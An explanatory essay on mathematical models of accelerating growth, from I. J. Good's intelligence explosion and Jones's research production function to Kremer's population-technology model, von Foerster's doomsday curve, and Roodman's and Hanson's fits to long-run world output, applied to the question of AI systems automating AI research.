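# Economic growth and AI progress when AI systems do research and build their successors

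## Exponential growth, accelerating growth and the output of research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, without further human help. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument is now a practical matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Economists and AI researchers now ask whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down once AI systems do the research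 that improves AI, and whether the wider economy follows.

Good's "unquestionably" assumes, without saying so, that improvements do not get harder faster than the designers get better. Suppose each new machine does design work at twice the speed of its predecessor. If each improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and improvements come faster and faster. If each takes three times as much work, it arrives in one and a half times the time. Every machine can still design a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion because the wait between machines keeps growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and add that the explosion may also not happen if the loop runs short of some input that the machines cannot supply.

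### Doubling times and singularities

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. At a constant growth rate, the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by the rate, so something that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so every doubling takes the same time. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". A savings account that earns 1% a year grows exponentially. In superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), world output has followed this pattern over the long run, doubling between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

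One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dy/dt = k y^(1+B)

Here y is the level of the quantity, dy/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and B is the acceleration exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, k y^B, so B determines how the growth rate changes as y increases.

| B | Growth rate after y doubles | Length of the next doubling, compared with the last | Kind of growth |
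|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | falls by 29% | 1.41 times as long | slower than exponential |
| 0 | unchanged | the same | exponential |
| 0.5 | rises by 41% | 0.71 times as long | hyperbolic |
| 1 | doubles | half as long | hyperbolic |

Growth with B above 0 is hyperbolic, and it has a strange property: the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, its singularity. How far off is that date? Climbing a small step dy takes a time of dy divided by the current speed, k y^(1+B). Adding up all those small times, from today's level y₀ to infinity, gives 1/(B k y₀^B). But k y₀^B is just today's growth rate, so

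time left to the singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away. With B = 0.5 it is 100 years away, and as B shrinks towards 0 the wait grows without limit, because growth at B = 0 is exponential and never reaches infinity. Halving either B or the growth rate doubles the time to the singularity. Anyone can look up the current growth rate of the world economy, but B has to come from a theory or from fitting a curve to past data.

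A well-known 1960 fit to world population by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues provides a check on the formula. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* gives their curve as roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years remaining until 2026, which corresponds to B of about 1. In 1960, with 66 years remaining, the curve puts population at 2.7 billion and its growth rate at one sixty-sixth, or 1.5% a year. With that growth rate and B of 1, the formula correctly gives 66 years. But population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2.1% and, by Roodman's account, has since halved, so the formula's result is reliable only if growth keeps following the equation.

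Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord retells a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. AI researchers run on computer chips and work on making chips faster, so each doubling of chip speed also doubles the researchers' speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and the whole series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. If every doubling took two years, ten of them would multiply chip speed about a thousandfold in twenty years. In the toy model, the same ten doublings take all but about a day and a half of the four years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings happen in that day and a half.

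The total time is also finite when doubling times shrink more slowly. Chan and colleagues work through a case of fully automated AI research in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and infinitely many would take about 19.

A singularity is a property of a model, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to reach infinity, since some limit that the equation omits must take over first. The model can still be useful before then, just as an exponential correctly describes the early growth of bacteria that will eventually fill their dish. A hyperbola that fits for only a few years might cover an enormous range of capability in those years. Ord also shows that some equations produce superexponential growth that never reaches infinity, so accelerating growth does not always lead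 to a singularity.

### What research effort buys

To find out whether Good's missing premise holds, one needs a way to put "harder" and "better" in the same units. The usual tool is a research production function, an equation for the speed of technical progress, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, that usually means total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). For AI, it often means software efficiency, the amount of AI work done with a fixed stock of computing hardware ("compute"). L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

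The parallelisation exponent λ describes how the pace of research changes when more people work on it at once. Doubling the staff usually yields less than twice the progress, because two teams may try the same idea or one may have to wait for the other's result. With λ = 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its researchers to double its pace.

Diminishing returns, β, describe how progress gets harder as the level of technology rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI. Researchers could remove duplicated text from their training data, or correct the balance between model size and quantity of data, but they could make each of those gains only once. Old discoveries also help with new ones, and β is the net effect. At β = 0, a constant research staff would keep technology growing at a constant rate. At β = 1, the same staff would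 add the same absolute amount each year. If technology rose from 100 to 101 in one year (1%), it would still rise by one unit a year after reaching 200 (0.5%).

The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5. Each time technology doubles, its growth rate halves, and restoring the old rate takes four times as many researchers. At r = 1 it would take twice as many, and at r = 2 only 41% more. r is also roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the number of researchers grows steadily at 4% a year and r is 0.5, technological growth settles at 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technological growth falls towards zero. This is a concern for rich economies even without AI. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that US growth has run well above its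 long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because education levels and the share of effort going into research were rising, and that growth at the frontier could slow markedly.

Now put machines in the researchers' place, and suppose that a doubling of the technology also doubles the amount of research labour they supply. At r = 0.5 the next doubling needs four times the labour to arrive on schedule and gets only twice as much, so progress slows. At r = 2 it gets more than it needs. The dividing line is r = 1, which is how Chan and colleagues state it too: below 1 progress fades, at 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. That is Good's missing premise with a number attached. (The letter is a trap for anyone who reads several papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + B, so that with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 his r is 1.5 where the ratio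 is 2.)

The equation counts research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates gains in efficiency, which in effect supply more copies of the existing researchers, from gains in capability, which widen the range of research tasks that AI can do at all. Chan and colleagues worry that economists have checked models of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. With unlimited labour, the equation allows unlimited progress in any period, although some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. Both objections seem right, but they count more against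 using the equation at the extremes than against using it to ask whether a growth rate is now rising or falling.

### Why an idea is unlike a tool

Research can also drive growth in a way that extra machinery cannot because many people can use the same idea at once. Romer (1990) calls an input rival if one person's use of it precludes another's. A lathe is rival because only one workshop can use it at a time, whereas the drawings for a shaft are non-rival because a thousand workshops can follow them at once. Patents and secrecy often partly prevent other people from using a non-rival input, so *Endogenous Technological Change* describes technology as non-rival but partially excludable.

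Building a second factory identical to the first, with the same number of workers and machines, doubles output, and nothing has to be invented again. Doubling the rival inputs alone is therefore enough to double output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns. A discovery is also worth more in a world with more people, because it takes the same effort to find and more people use it. Michael Kremer built his 1993 model of population and technology on that fact.

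AI research uses both rival and non-rival inputs. A better training method is non-rival because a company that finds one can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Compute is rival because chip time used by one automated researcher isn't available to another. A company can copy an expert AI system as often as it likes, but it can only run as many copies at once as its hardware allows.

### Effort, capability and output

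When people say that AI is accelerating, they may mean that more research effort is going in, that AI systems are becoming more capable at a rising rate, or that the economy is producing more. Cunningham and colleagues give each its own equation. Human labour and AI capability together produce better algorithms, better algorithms and training compute produce AI capability, and AI capability is an input to economic output. An elasticity measures the strength of each link as the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises output by 0.2%, then 1% better algorithms raise output by 0.1%.

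Research effort can rise sharply without speeding up progress. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it has taken substantially more research labour just to sustain the same rate of improvement. Capability can also rise without new ideas if a company trains with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms can improve at an accelerating rate while capability does not, for instance if there is a hard ceiling on what models can do.

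Capability also lacks a natural unit. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that the same programs improve exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and that neither measure is the correct one. A claim that capability is growing superexponentially therefore means little until the scale is known. Software efficiency avoids this problem because getting twice the work from the same chip counts as a doubling by anyone's measure, which is a good part of why it appeals to modellers. But a model of software efficiency describes growth in the supply of AI labour and does not directly describe growth in intelligence, which was Good's subject.

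The phrase "intelligence explosion" is also now used in senses that differ from Good's. For Chan and colleagues it means that AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could happen without a mathematical singularity.

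Economic output is easier to define. Gross world product is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Of the three measures, it is the least directly connected to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems rapidly become better at the narrow set of skills needed to improve algorithms, without becoming much better at the broad range of work that people pay for. Chan and colleagues concede that even broadly superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress a great deal, because experiments take time to run and somebody has to build the supply chains for specialised materials.

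## Population and technology: the model behind accelerating growth

Human researchers alone can sustain a loop in which researchers improve technology and better technology supplies more researchers. For most of history, food limited their number. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this older loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Others had already noticed that world population followed a hyperbola, and Kremer derived that curve from assumptions about how people invent things and how many people the land can feed.

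### From three premises to a hyperbola

Kremer's first premise is that each person has some small chance of inventing something, and that this chance does not depend on how many other people are alive. Two hundred million people will then have twice as many ideas a year as one hundred million. The second premise is Romer's point that ideas are non-rival, so a new kind of plough raises the productivity of a large population by as much as that of a small one. If each idea also adds a fixed percentage to the level of technology A, then

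growth rate of technology = g × p

where p is population and g measures how inventive the average person is. This is the research production function with λ = 1 and β = 0: no duplicated work, and no tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

The third premise comes from Thomas Malthus. There is some level of income at which population holds steady. Above it population grows, and below it population shrinks. Since the amount of land is fixed, extra people reduce output per head, so a better technology makes people richer only until there are enough more of them to bring income back down. Kremer writes output as A × p^α, with α somewhere near two thirds. Output per head is then A / p^(1−α). Holding that at the subsistence level m gives

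p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α at two thirds, population rises with the cube of technology. If technology doubles, the same land can support eight times as many people, because eight times as many people halve output per head and the doubled technology restores it. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms, or 1/(1−α) times as fast in general. Technology grows at g × p, so

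growth rate of population = g × p / (1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to the level, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1.

The assumption that β = 0 looks too generous, and Kremer shows how much depends on it. With the general research production function, B becomes λ − β(1−α). If each inventor adds a constant absolute amount to technology instead of a constant percentage, then β = 1 and B falls from 1 to about two thirds, so growth still accelerates. It accelerates whenever the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1−α, or about one third. The threshold in the previous section was r = 1 because doubling technology there doubled the supply of research labour. In Kremer's Malthusian world it multiplies that supply by eight, so research can get harder quite quickly without stopping the acceleration.

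Some separate evidence supports the Malthusian premise. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology had produced larger populations but not noticeably richer ones.

### A million years of estimates

Kremer first tested the model on world population. He compiled 37 estimates, from 125,000 people a million years ago to 4.45 billion in 1980, and compared each with the growth rate until the next date. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, whereas there should be no relationship if technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Population estimates by three other scholars gave slopes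 between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated the exponent B from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

The 92% overstates how well the model fits, because nearly all the variation in growth rates comes from the last two centuries. Ancient rates are so close to zero that the line can be wrong about them by a factor of ten with little effect on the fit. In Kremer's own table, population grew 0.069% a year in the thousand years after 4000 BC, when there were 7 million people, but only 0.056% a year in the two centuries after AD 1, when there were 170 million, 24 times as many. Kremer finds some sign of a break around 200 BC and suggests that the settlement of empty land, or biological evolution, may have added to growth before then. He also points out that growth does rise when averaged over periods long enough to smooth out wars and plagues, from less than 0.001% a year before 10,000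 BC to 0.037% from then to AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, examines the same question using one divided by population, which falls in a straight line over time if B is 1. Nielsen finds three straight stretches (10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200, and 1400 to 1950) and takes them as evidence of remarkable stability. But the first line is about six and a half times as steep as the second, and extending it forwards implies an infinite population at around AD 103. In Kremer's model, this would mean that the average person became much less inventive at some point in antiquity, which the model does not explain. The ancient population figures may also be too unreliable for this analysis.

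So the first test rules out steady exponential growth, at least over the very long run. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the acceleration, since some other factor could have driven both population and its growth rate. Kremer concedes that population adds little to the regression once it includes a suitably chosen exponential function of the calendar year.

He can exclude one rival explanation, that inventions lead to further inventions regardless of how many people there are. To match the historical curve, technology's growth rate would then have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, which clearly did not happen. It would be odd if inventions had once fed on each other that strongly and stopped only recently, just as science became systematic.

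The fit also cannot determine λ and β separately, since many pairs of values give a B of about 1. To estimate each one, Kremer adds modern data. He assumes that the leading economies are in a steady state, with technology growing 2% a year and population 1%, and gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. These values make r equal to 2, which is high and is just the ratio of technology growth to population growth. If Jones is right that a rising share of people in research has temporarily lifted modern growth, part of that 2% does not come from population growth and the true r is lower.

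### Regions the sea cut off

Comparing countries today would not settle the matter, because ideas spread between countries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was richer than Zaire despite having far fewer people, because Belgians could use technology that other people had invented. A fair comparison needs places that could not copy from each other. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania for about eleven thousand years.

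All of them began with roughly the same tools. If they also began with roughly the same population density, the largest region had the most people and therefore the most inventors, so by 1500 it should have had the best technology and the densest population. The last column below gives the densities Kremer calculated from the model after choosing g to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's people per km² |
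|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The technological ranking matches the prediction. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had once made bone tools but lost the skill, and the last people on Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the probability of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four surviving regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

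This test addresses the explanation that the first test could not rule out, that technology simply accelerated over time. If that were true, all the regions should have reached the same level, because they had the same number of years. But Kremer infers the early populations from land area, and a larger landmass also has more climates and more wild species worth domesticating. Five regions are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of having more inventors.

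The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than it predicts their densities. It puts the density of the Americas at about a sixth of the true figure. To match the Old World, Kremer needs population growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points for every billion people, more than six times the slope from his first test. With 407 million people in 1500, that slope implies growth of 1.4% a year, and the formula from the previous section then gives a singularity 73 years later, in the 1570s. The world's population actually grew about 0.25% a year in that century. Kremer calls the assumptions behind the calculation heroic, and shows that a larger starting population, with the world treated as a single unit, would reduce the required slope to 0.85. The comparison seems to be fair evidence that more people meant more technology, but not a reliable measure of how much more.

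### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known use of the hyperbola is older than Kremer's explanation of it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and their reasoning had little economics in it. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills up. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with nature better than a small one and grow faster. They fitted a curve that allowed for this and got

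population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was 7%, over nearly two thousand years.

The singularity at 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the calculation could not identify Friday the 13th as the exact day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper contains other jokes, including that the formula, run backwards, dates the first human being to 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and his two co-authors were more serious about crowding. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", because technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations.

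On 13 November 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives growth of 0.83% for the year. At that rate, population doubles in 83 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under von Foerster's formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

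The forecast looked good for a surprisingly long time. The table compares the formula with the population figures that Kremer used.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

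In the 1960s, world population was above the doomsday formula's forecast. Its growth rate fell below the formula's during the 1970s, but the head start kept population above the forecast for roughly another twenty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The growth rate was therefore an earlier sign than the population total that the formula's central assumption, that growth rises with population, had failed.

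### Why more output stopped producing more people

The usual date for the peak in world population growth is 1968, at about 2.1% a year, though *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts it in 1963. Both dates are within a decade of the *Doomsday* paper.

The cause was the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as a country gets richer and birth rates later fall too. Parents with higher wages give up more income for each hour they spend on children, and women with schooling and jobs of their own tend to have fewer children. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* also cites contraception and the move to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to build a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They listed heavy taxes on larger families among the proposals being discussed at the time. According to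 Shendruk, the birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. Cohen says the forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children.

Kremer's full model includes this turn. The simple version assumes that population adjusts to a new technology at once. But raising children takes time, which limits how fast population can grow, while the pace of invention keeps rising with the number of inventors. Eventually population cannot keep up, and income per head begins to climb. Kremer then assumes that higher income speeds up population growth when people are poor and slows it when they are rich. Once income passes the level at which population growth is fastest, every further improvement in technology makes people richer and their families smaller. Accelerating population growth therefore leads to its own slowdown, without famine or a shortage of land. Kremer wrote a quarter of a century after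 the peak, so he explained the slowdown rather than predicted it. However, he based the assumption about family size on separate studies of income and fertility, and did not add it just to make the model fit. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, later built a growth model with the same broad shape, in which living standards barely move for thousands of years and then rise dramatically in less than two centuries.

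Only one link of the loop broke, the one from extra output to extra people. More people still have more ideas, and everyone can still use them. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. After that, the number of researchers can grow only if a larger share of people go into research, and that share cannot rise forever, so technological growth would eventually fade. The loop matters again for AI because output can buy machines, and if machines can do research, extra output might again lead to more ideas.

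Kremer's simple model has another gap. With income fixed at subsistence, output merely rises in step with population, whereas actual output per head has risen enormously. Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues fill the gap with a pair of equations that track population and output together. They write S for the surplus, meaning output per head above subsistence:

growth rate of population = a × S

growth rate of S = b × p

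A larger surplus per person (S) makes population (p) grow faster, and vice versa. Over time S becomes proportional to p, so population follows a hyperbola with B = 1, as in Kremer's simple model. The total surplus, S × p, then rises with the square of population, so it reaches infinity at the same date but along a different curve, with B = 0.5. In an extended version, Korotayev and his colleagues add literacy, which speeds up the growth of the surplus and slows the growth of population. Population then levels off while output per person keeps rising. Output is therefore a better measure than population for testing whether acceleration has continued since the 1960s.

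## Two ways to extend ten thousand years of output

In 1990 dollars, the world produced about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is a guess, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each. Between those dates, the growth rate may have risen steadily with the size of the economy, as on a hyperbola, or it may have jumped a few times, with long stretches of exponential growth between the jumps. Both descriptions fit the record quite well, but they give very different forecasts for the next hundred years.

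### A hyperbola with luck in it

A plain hyperbola leaves no room for the Black Death. Once you know output today, the curve fixes output on every later date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds chance to the curve. Over a short time dt, output Y changes by

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s produces the hyperbolic growth described in earlier sections. δ is a constant rate of decay, as people forget skills and tools wear out. dW is a random shock, as likely to be good as bad, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because the growth rate depends on Y, the effects of shocks compound. A plague that cuts output also slows growth afterwards, while an early invention speeds it up. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BC. One reached its singularity by 3000 BC, and some had not done so by AD 5000.

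Equations like this are usually hard to fit to data, but this one becomes easier if we let X be 1/Y^B. On a hyperbola, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, just as one divided by population does when B is 1. With the shocks added, X follows a process already well known in finance, and an exact formula gives the probability of any level of output at one date, given output at the date before. Roodman looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the 35 steps in the historical series most probable. Those steps range from five thousand years to nine. Unlike Kremer's regressions, the formula can handle this range because it builds long-run uncertainty out of many small shocks. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

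The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. The median date of the singularity is 2047, give or take 16 years. The fitted model puts the chance of avoiding a singularity at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make one possible but avoidable. Starting the series a million years ago, or using annual figures after 1950 instead of one every ten years, moves B to between 0.43 and 0.63 and the date to between 2041 and 2073.

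Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this is a weak test because Roodman fitted the model to that same output. For a harder test, Roodman refitted it to only the data before each date and checked where the next observation fell in the predicted range. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. Independent shocks should not produce runs like these. The industrial revolution and the steady growth of recent decades probably both had lasting causes that the equation omits, and the margin of 16 years does not account for them.

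The version that starts a million years ago has an odder problem, because it gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that either our species was very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, and thinks it surely is incomplete.

### Why the fit gives 2047 instead of 2080

The formula from the first section gives a much later date, 2080. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, the singularity comes 1/(0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 61 years after 2019.

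The difference arises because Roodman's equation starts from the current level of output, rather than the current growth rate, and calculates the growth rate for that level on the fitted curve. For 2019, his estimates imply growth of about 7.1%. With that rate, the formula gives 25 years, and the random shocks delay the median by about another three, to 2047. The table applies the same calculation to earlier dates, using Roodman's output series.

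| Year | World output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Yearly growth on the fitted curve | Actual yearly growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.74 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870 | 1.13 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913 | 2.77 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1960 | 8.4 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 1980 | 20.0 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 36.8 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 2019 | 73.6 | 7.1% | |

For about a century after 1870, the economy grew at least twice as fast as the curve. The boom raised output to levels where the curve implies very high growth, but actual growth then slowed. The early singularity date therefore depends heavily on the boom and hardly at all on what has happened since. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median singularity year was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved it to 2047.

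In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then Roodman's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined what the model implies for this century. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. He reads the model as giving an even chance of growth that fast by 2043, but he doubts the date.

One of his reasons is that the model starts from 7% growth. The richest economies have been growing at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes nearly two doublings of the growth rate, and two more nearly reach 30%. In effect, the model skips half of the doublings, and the slower half, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5%, roughly the recent world average, the median date for 30% growth moved to about 2075. Starting from 2% moved it to 2110 or later. He does not claim that these later dates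 are right, since the recent past may have been unusually slow, but they show how much the forecast depends on starting from a growth rate higher than the world's actual rate.

A cruder version of the argument has the same weakness. By Davidson's account, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The argument is that the next tenfold rise should come within decades, because the first took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred. But on a hyperbola each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the last, so growth would have reached 30% around 1950.

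### When explosion turns into collapse

The equation also omits anything that might run out. To see what happens when something does, Roodman built a larger model, without random shocks, in which five inputs produce output:

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

A is technology, K is capital, P is population, H is education and skill, and R is natural resources. Part of each year's output goes into increasing the first four, which also depreciate. Growth in this model is very unstable. Roodman starts population at 1 and sets technology, capital, and education and skill to a single, much lower value. If that value is 0.03117, the economy grows very slowly for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. If it is 0.03107, the economy shrinks and never recovers.

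In these runs, natural resources stay fixed at 1, as land does in Kremer's model, and a fixed stock does not prevent the explosion. Roodman then lets resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production uses them up:

dR/dt = 0.001 R − 0.01 Y

Resources increase as long as output is less than a tenth of the stock. They build up slowly for most of the simulation, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Once output passes a tenth of the stock, it uses up resources faster than they renew, and economic growth speeds up the depletion. Because the formula multiplies the inputs together, output falls to zero when resources run out.

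Roodman chose the depletion numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The simulation also leaves out any response to scarcity, such as a move to cleaner energy. It still shows that a model of accelerating growth need not be rejected for predicting infinite output, because with one more term the same kind of model accelerates for millennia and never reaches infinity. Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and thinks it could spike or plunge.

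### Growth in steps

An earlier paper by the economist Robin Hanson, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), instead divides two million years of output into foraging, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate.

The simplest way to combine such modes is to add them up. The slowest one starts out largest and dominates for a long time. A faster one can grow inside it for thousands of years, too small to notice, until it overtakes. In a version of the paper from May 2000, Hanson found that this needed four modes to fit well, one of which doubled every 58 years and matched no recognisable stage of history. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for simple addition. He therefore preferred a formula that lets each change be sudden or slow. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

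output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

At a = 1 this is ordinary addition. When a is large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, so the change is abrupt. When a is close to 0, the two blend for a long time. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

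| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Growth in output attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | around 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

This fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which had its singularity in 2004. The comparison is biased toward the steps because they have eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three.

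Hanson suggests that an economy capable of doubling every few years could have spent millennia doubling every nine hundred years because a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. The new mode would then begin as a small sector that already grows at roughly the speed the whole economy will later reach. His tentative example is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

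The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy grew about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next jump is of similar size, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This range is narrow because of the formula Hanson chose, although he called the estimate remarkably precise. In the four-mode version, which fits almost as well, the same reasoning gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

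The timing is even less certain. If industry multiplies output as much as foraging or farming did, Hanson's preferred version puts the next mode in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper. The four-mode version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if the comparison is with the growth of animal brains before humans. In the final abstract, from December 2000, Hanson writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days. That level of caution is about right, because the record contains only two or three past jumps.

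Recent growth is a problem for this description too. In the preferred version, industry becomes the larger part in 2020, when world growth should be about halfway between the two modes' rates, or 5.5% a year. Growth should then keep rising towards a rate that doubles output every six years, which Hanson later repeated in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. In Roodman's series, output took 19 years to double after 2000. That is growth of 3.7% a year, slower than in the 1960s. Hanson's data came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who adjusted growth since 1800 upwards to account for better and more varied goods. Adding that adjustment, about 0.7 percentage points a year, to Roodman's figure still leaves growth well below 5.5%.

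The two descriptions are more similar than they look. Between foraging and farming, Hanson's growth rate rises about 250-fold while output rises about 480-fold, as it would on a hyperbola with B of about 0.9. The change from farming to industry gives a B of about 0.95. As Roodman notes, an endless series of such jumps would also end in a singularity. The descriptions differ in whether growth keeps accelerating between the jumps.

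### With and without a new mechanism

Neither curve explains why growth accelerates. Roodman's equation makes most sense if extra output still leads to more people, a link that, according to Davidson, broke around 1880. He attributes the steady growth in the leading economies since then to the number of researchers rising while research has become harder.

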